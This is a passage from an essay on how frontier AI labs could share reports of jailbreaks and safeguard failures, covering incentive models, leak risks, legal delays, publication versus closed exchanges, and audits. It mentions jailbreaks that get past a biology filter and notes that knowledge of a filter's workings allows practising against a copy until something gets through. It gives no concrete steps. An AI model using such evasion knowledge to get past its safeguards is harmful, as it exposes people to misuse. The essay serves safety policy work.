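Each lab is better off by 3 if it withholds, whatever the others do. If the labs decide separately, none reports and each gets 0, although each would get 5 if they all reported.

An exchange can change this by requiring reciprocity. It holds the reports until everyone has sent one, and shares them only with labs that contributed. A lab then gains 5 if it contributes and 0 if it doesn't. But the rule doesn't work for a very small group. If two labs swap reports, each loses 1, because it gives up 3 and receives 2. With three labs, each gains 1. So an exchange may need several members ready to contribute from the start.

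A lab can still cheat by reporting a trivial flaw and withholding a serious one. The threat of exclusion can discourage this if the exchange is likely to last. Suppose there is a 50% chance after each round that the exchange continues. A lab that always reports serious flaws can expect 5 a round for two rounds on average, or 10 in all. A lab that withholds once gets 8 and, if the others notice and exclude it, nothing more, so it would do better to report. But if the others notice only a quarter of the time, a lab that withholds once can expect 8 + 0.5 × 0.75 × 10 = 11.75, which is more than it would get by reporting. If the chance of continuing is 90%, always reporting yields 50 and withholding once only 41.75, even with the same poor detection.

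These numbers don't include the harm that excluding a lab can cause. If the lab never hears about the pathogen jailbreak, an attacker can use the lab's model against people who had no part in the dispute. An exchange could avoid this by sending urgent warnings to everyone and excluding cheats only from less urgent material, such as test data, though that would weaken the punishment.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, found the same problem in a mathematical model of two companies. Sharing lets each company reach a given level of security for less money, so each spends less. Overall security may rise or fall, but both companies gain. Each can gain still more by breaking the agreement to share and relying on the other's work. Gordon and colleagues also mention that a company has a further reason to withhold information if it wins customers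 when its rival is hacked, but their model leaves this out.

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models competing companies and finds that sharing becomes more valuable, not less, as their products become more alike. When one company shares more, the other does too. Part of the gain comes from customers trusting the products more, and another part comes from weaker price competition, which is good for the companies but not for their customers.

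Frontier labs sell similar products, so on this model they should have a lot to gain from sharing. But both papers are theoretical, and neither measured what companies did. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, companies sometimes withhold information because they worry about privacy and antitrust law, their sales and share price, and competitors who take information and give none back.

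### How the risk of a leak grows

Even a lab that trusts its partners' motives may doubt that they can keep a secret. Gal-Or and Ghose describe two early cases involving CERT, a government-sponsored centre that collected reports of software flaws. In 2003 a security company cut ties with CERT, accusing it of passing the company's findings to potential competitors. The same year, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details on a public mailing list.

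Suppose each recipient independently has a 5% chance of leaking a report. The chance that all n recipients keep it secret is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is about 19% for four recipients and 64% for twenty.

Adding a fifth recipient raises the risk of a leak by about 4 percentage points. If the warning is worth 2 units to that recipient, as in the game above, the group gains from including it unless a leak would do more than about 49 units of damage. The twentieth recipient adds only about 2 points, because the secret has probably leaked by then. Being selective therefore matters most for the first few members.

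Leaks may not be independent. If all the recipients read reports on one platform, and the only danger is a break-in there, the risk stays at 5% however many join, but a single break-in would expose everything the labs had shared. Recipients also differ in how likely they are to leak. If three have a 1% chance of leaking and a fourth has a 40% chance, the chance of at least one leak is about 42%, and nearly all of that risk comes from the fourth. People may also take less care in a large group, where it is harder to trace a leak. An exchange can make tracing easier by wording each recipient's copy slightly differently.

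The risk of a leak depends as much on how long recipients keep a report as on how many receive it. If each recipient has a 5% chance of leaking it in a year, four who keep it for five years are as likely to leak it as twenty who keep it for one. If the four delete it after a month, the risk that any of them leaks it falls to about 1.7%. Early deletion works well for many jailbreaks, which lose their value to attackers once the labs have repaired their models. It works less well for dangerous biological facts, because people can remember them and no repair makes them harmless.

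### Hidden bad news, missing members and useless reports

Members can use an exchange to keep bad news among themselves. In the 1980s a campaign group called the Critical Mass Energy Project asked the nuclear regulator for INPO reports on events at power plants. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the regulator could withhold the reports because INPO had provided them voluntarily and did not normally make them public. Secrecy probably made the reports franker, but people who lived near the plants couldn't read them. An AI lab could likewise tell rivals about a failed safeguard, claim credit for sharing it, and say nothing to its customers. Excessive redaction in outside reviews also keeps bad news from the public.

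Membership rules can also exclude people who need the information. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, large companies gain more from sharing than small ones, so the largest labs have the most reason to join and to write the rules. A startup outside the exchange may leave a flaw unrepaired that every large lab knows about. Academics who find jailbreaks can warn the labs, but they can't learn from the exchange whether someone else has found a worse version. The Forum's planned trial with other frontier companies wouldn't help universities. Open membership wouldn't fully solve the problem, because it also admits members who take information without sharing any, as happened with AIS.

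Lawyers can slow an exchange down or stop it. Nextgov/FCW's *Vital cyber data-sharing law appears likely to expire amid looming government shutdown* (2025) quotes the lawyer Michael McLaughlin in September 2025, shortly before the 2015 cybersecurity law first lapsed. He said that some of his clients would have to stop sharing certain information with the government on the day the law expired. Congress has since renewed it for a few months at a time. On 1 November 2026, 35 business associations wrote that fast sharing depends on the legal certainty the law provides, MeriTalk reports. The associations would benefit from the law's protection against lawsuits, but McLaughlin's advice suggests that legal uncertainty does reduce sharing. In the sharing game, a law that may soon expire also makes future rounds less likely, which weakens the reason to contribute today.

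If lawyers take ten days to approve each warning and attackers need two days to learn a new jailbreak, most warnings will arrive after the attacks they describe. Labs can save time by approving a standard form in advance, as AIS does with its fixed format. But a form with few fields leads to vague reports. A lawyer would readily approve "A long conversation got past our biology filter," for example, but it has too little detail to be of much use to a rival's engineer.

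Lawyers, privacy staff and security staff each have a reason to delete details, and often nobody is responsible for checking whether the remaining text is useful. In aviation, NASA's analysts do this, and they can phone the reporter before they remove the name. An AI exchange could employ engineers to do the same. They could try a reported attack on a test model, ask the sending lab for a missing step, and forward the answer without revealing who had asked.

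### Open publication or a closed exchange?

Publishing safety research avoids many of these problems. Anyone can read a published paper and check it for mistakes, and nobody can quietly suppress conclusions that embarrass a member. Publication also brings researchers credit, which offsets some of what a lab loses by sharing. In the game, a lab would report even without a reciprocity rule if credit and recruitment were worth more than 3.

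Scrutiny by rivals and strangers gave people more reason to trust a US encryption standard than a private assurance would have. In 1997 the US standards agency, NIST, invited designs for the new standard. Cryptographers from around the world submitted 15 candidates and, from 1998, spent about two years trying to break them in public. NIST chose a Belgian design in 2000, and in 2003 the American government approved it for top-secret information.

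But good encryption stays safe when everyone knows how it works, because its security depends on a secret key that the user can change. Many AI safeguards have nothing like a key, so someone who knows exactly how a biology filter works can practise against a copy until something gets through. The encryption contest is therefore a better argument for publishing test standards and general research than for publishing a flaw that labs haven't fixed.

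Supporters of closed exchanges also reply that some safety work would otherwise not be shared at all. A lab's lawyers may let four rivals read a report under contract but never let the lab publish it, because it describes a trade secret or would attract bad press.

This is a good argument for work that a lab would never have published, but it doesn't apply to work that the lab would have published without the exchange. Researchers could look for signs that exchanges reduce publication by comparing how much safety work each lab published before and after joining, although labs may publish less for other reasons too.

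An exchange can also use the two approaches in sequence. NASA receives reports confidentially, then publishes many of them without names in a database that people have searched more than 420,000 times since 2006. An AI exchange could send a jailbreak privately to the labs whose models need fixing, then publish an account of it after a fixed period. A fixed deadline would stop members from postponing publication whenever the news was bad. The exchange could make exceptions for dangerous biological details and for flaws in open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

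### How outsiders can spot an empty exchange

An exchange can publish a good deal about its own work without revealing what its members told each other:

| What to look at | Working exchange | Empty exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Several members regularly send reports | One member sends nearly all of them |
| Speed | It publishes the typical time from discovery to warning and from warning to repair | It says only that sharing is fast |
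| Results | It describes repairs that members made because of a warning | It counts the items sent |
| Bad news | It reports late warnings, leaks and departures | It reports only successes |
| Members who give nothing | They lose some access | They receive everything |

AIS was doing poorly on the first test even when it was sharing more than ten million items a year. Its auditors could see the problem because a law required regular inspections and gave them access to the figures. No equivalent audit of the Forum's exchange is public.

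Outsiders can partly test whether an exchange works. When a member lab has fixed a jailbreak, researchers could try it on the other members' models and on those of similar companies outside the exchange. If the members' models resisted it within days and the others remained vulnerable for months, sharing would be a likely explanation, though the members might also have better security teams.

A drill would give clearer evidence. An auditor could put a harmless invented flaw into a few test systems at each lab and give one lab the details. The auditor could then publish how many other labs received a warning, how long it took to reach them, and how many could repair the flaw from the warning alone.
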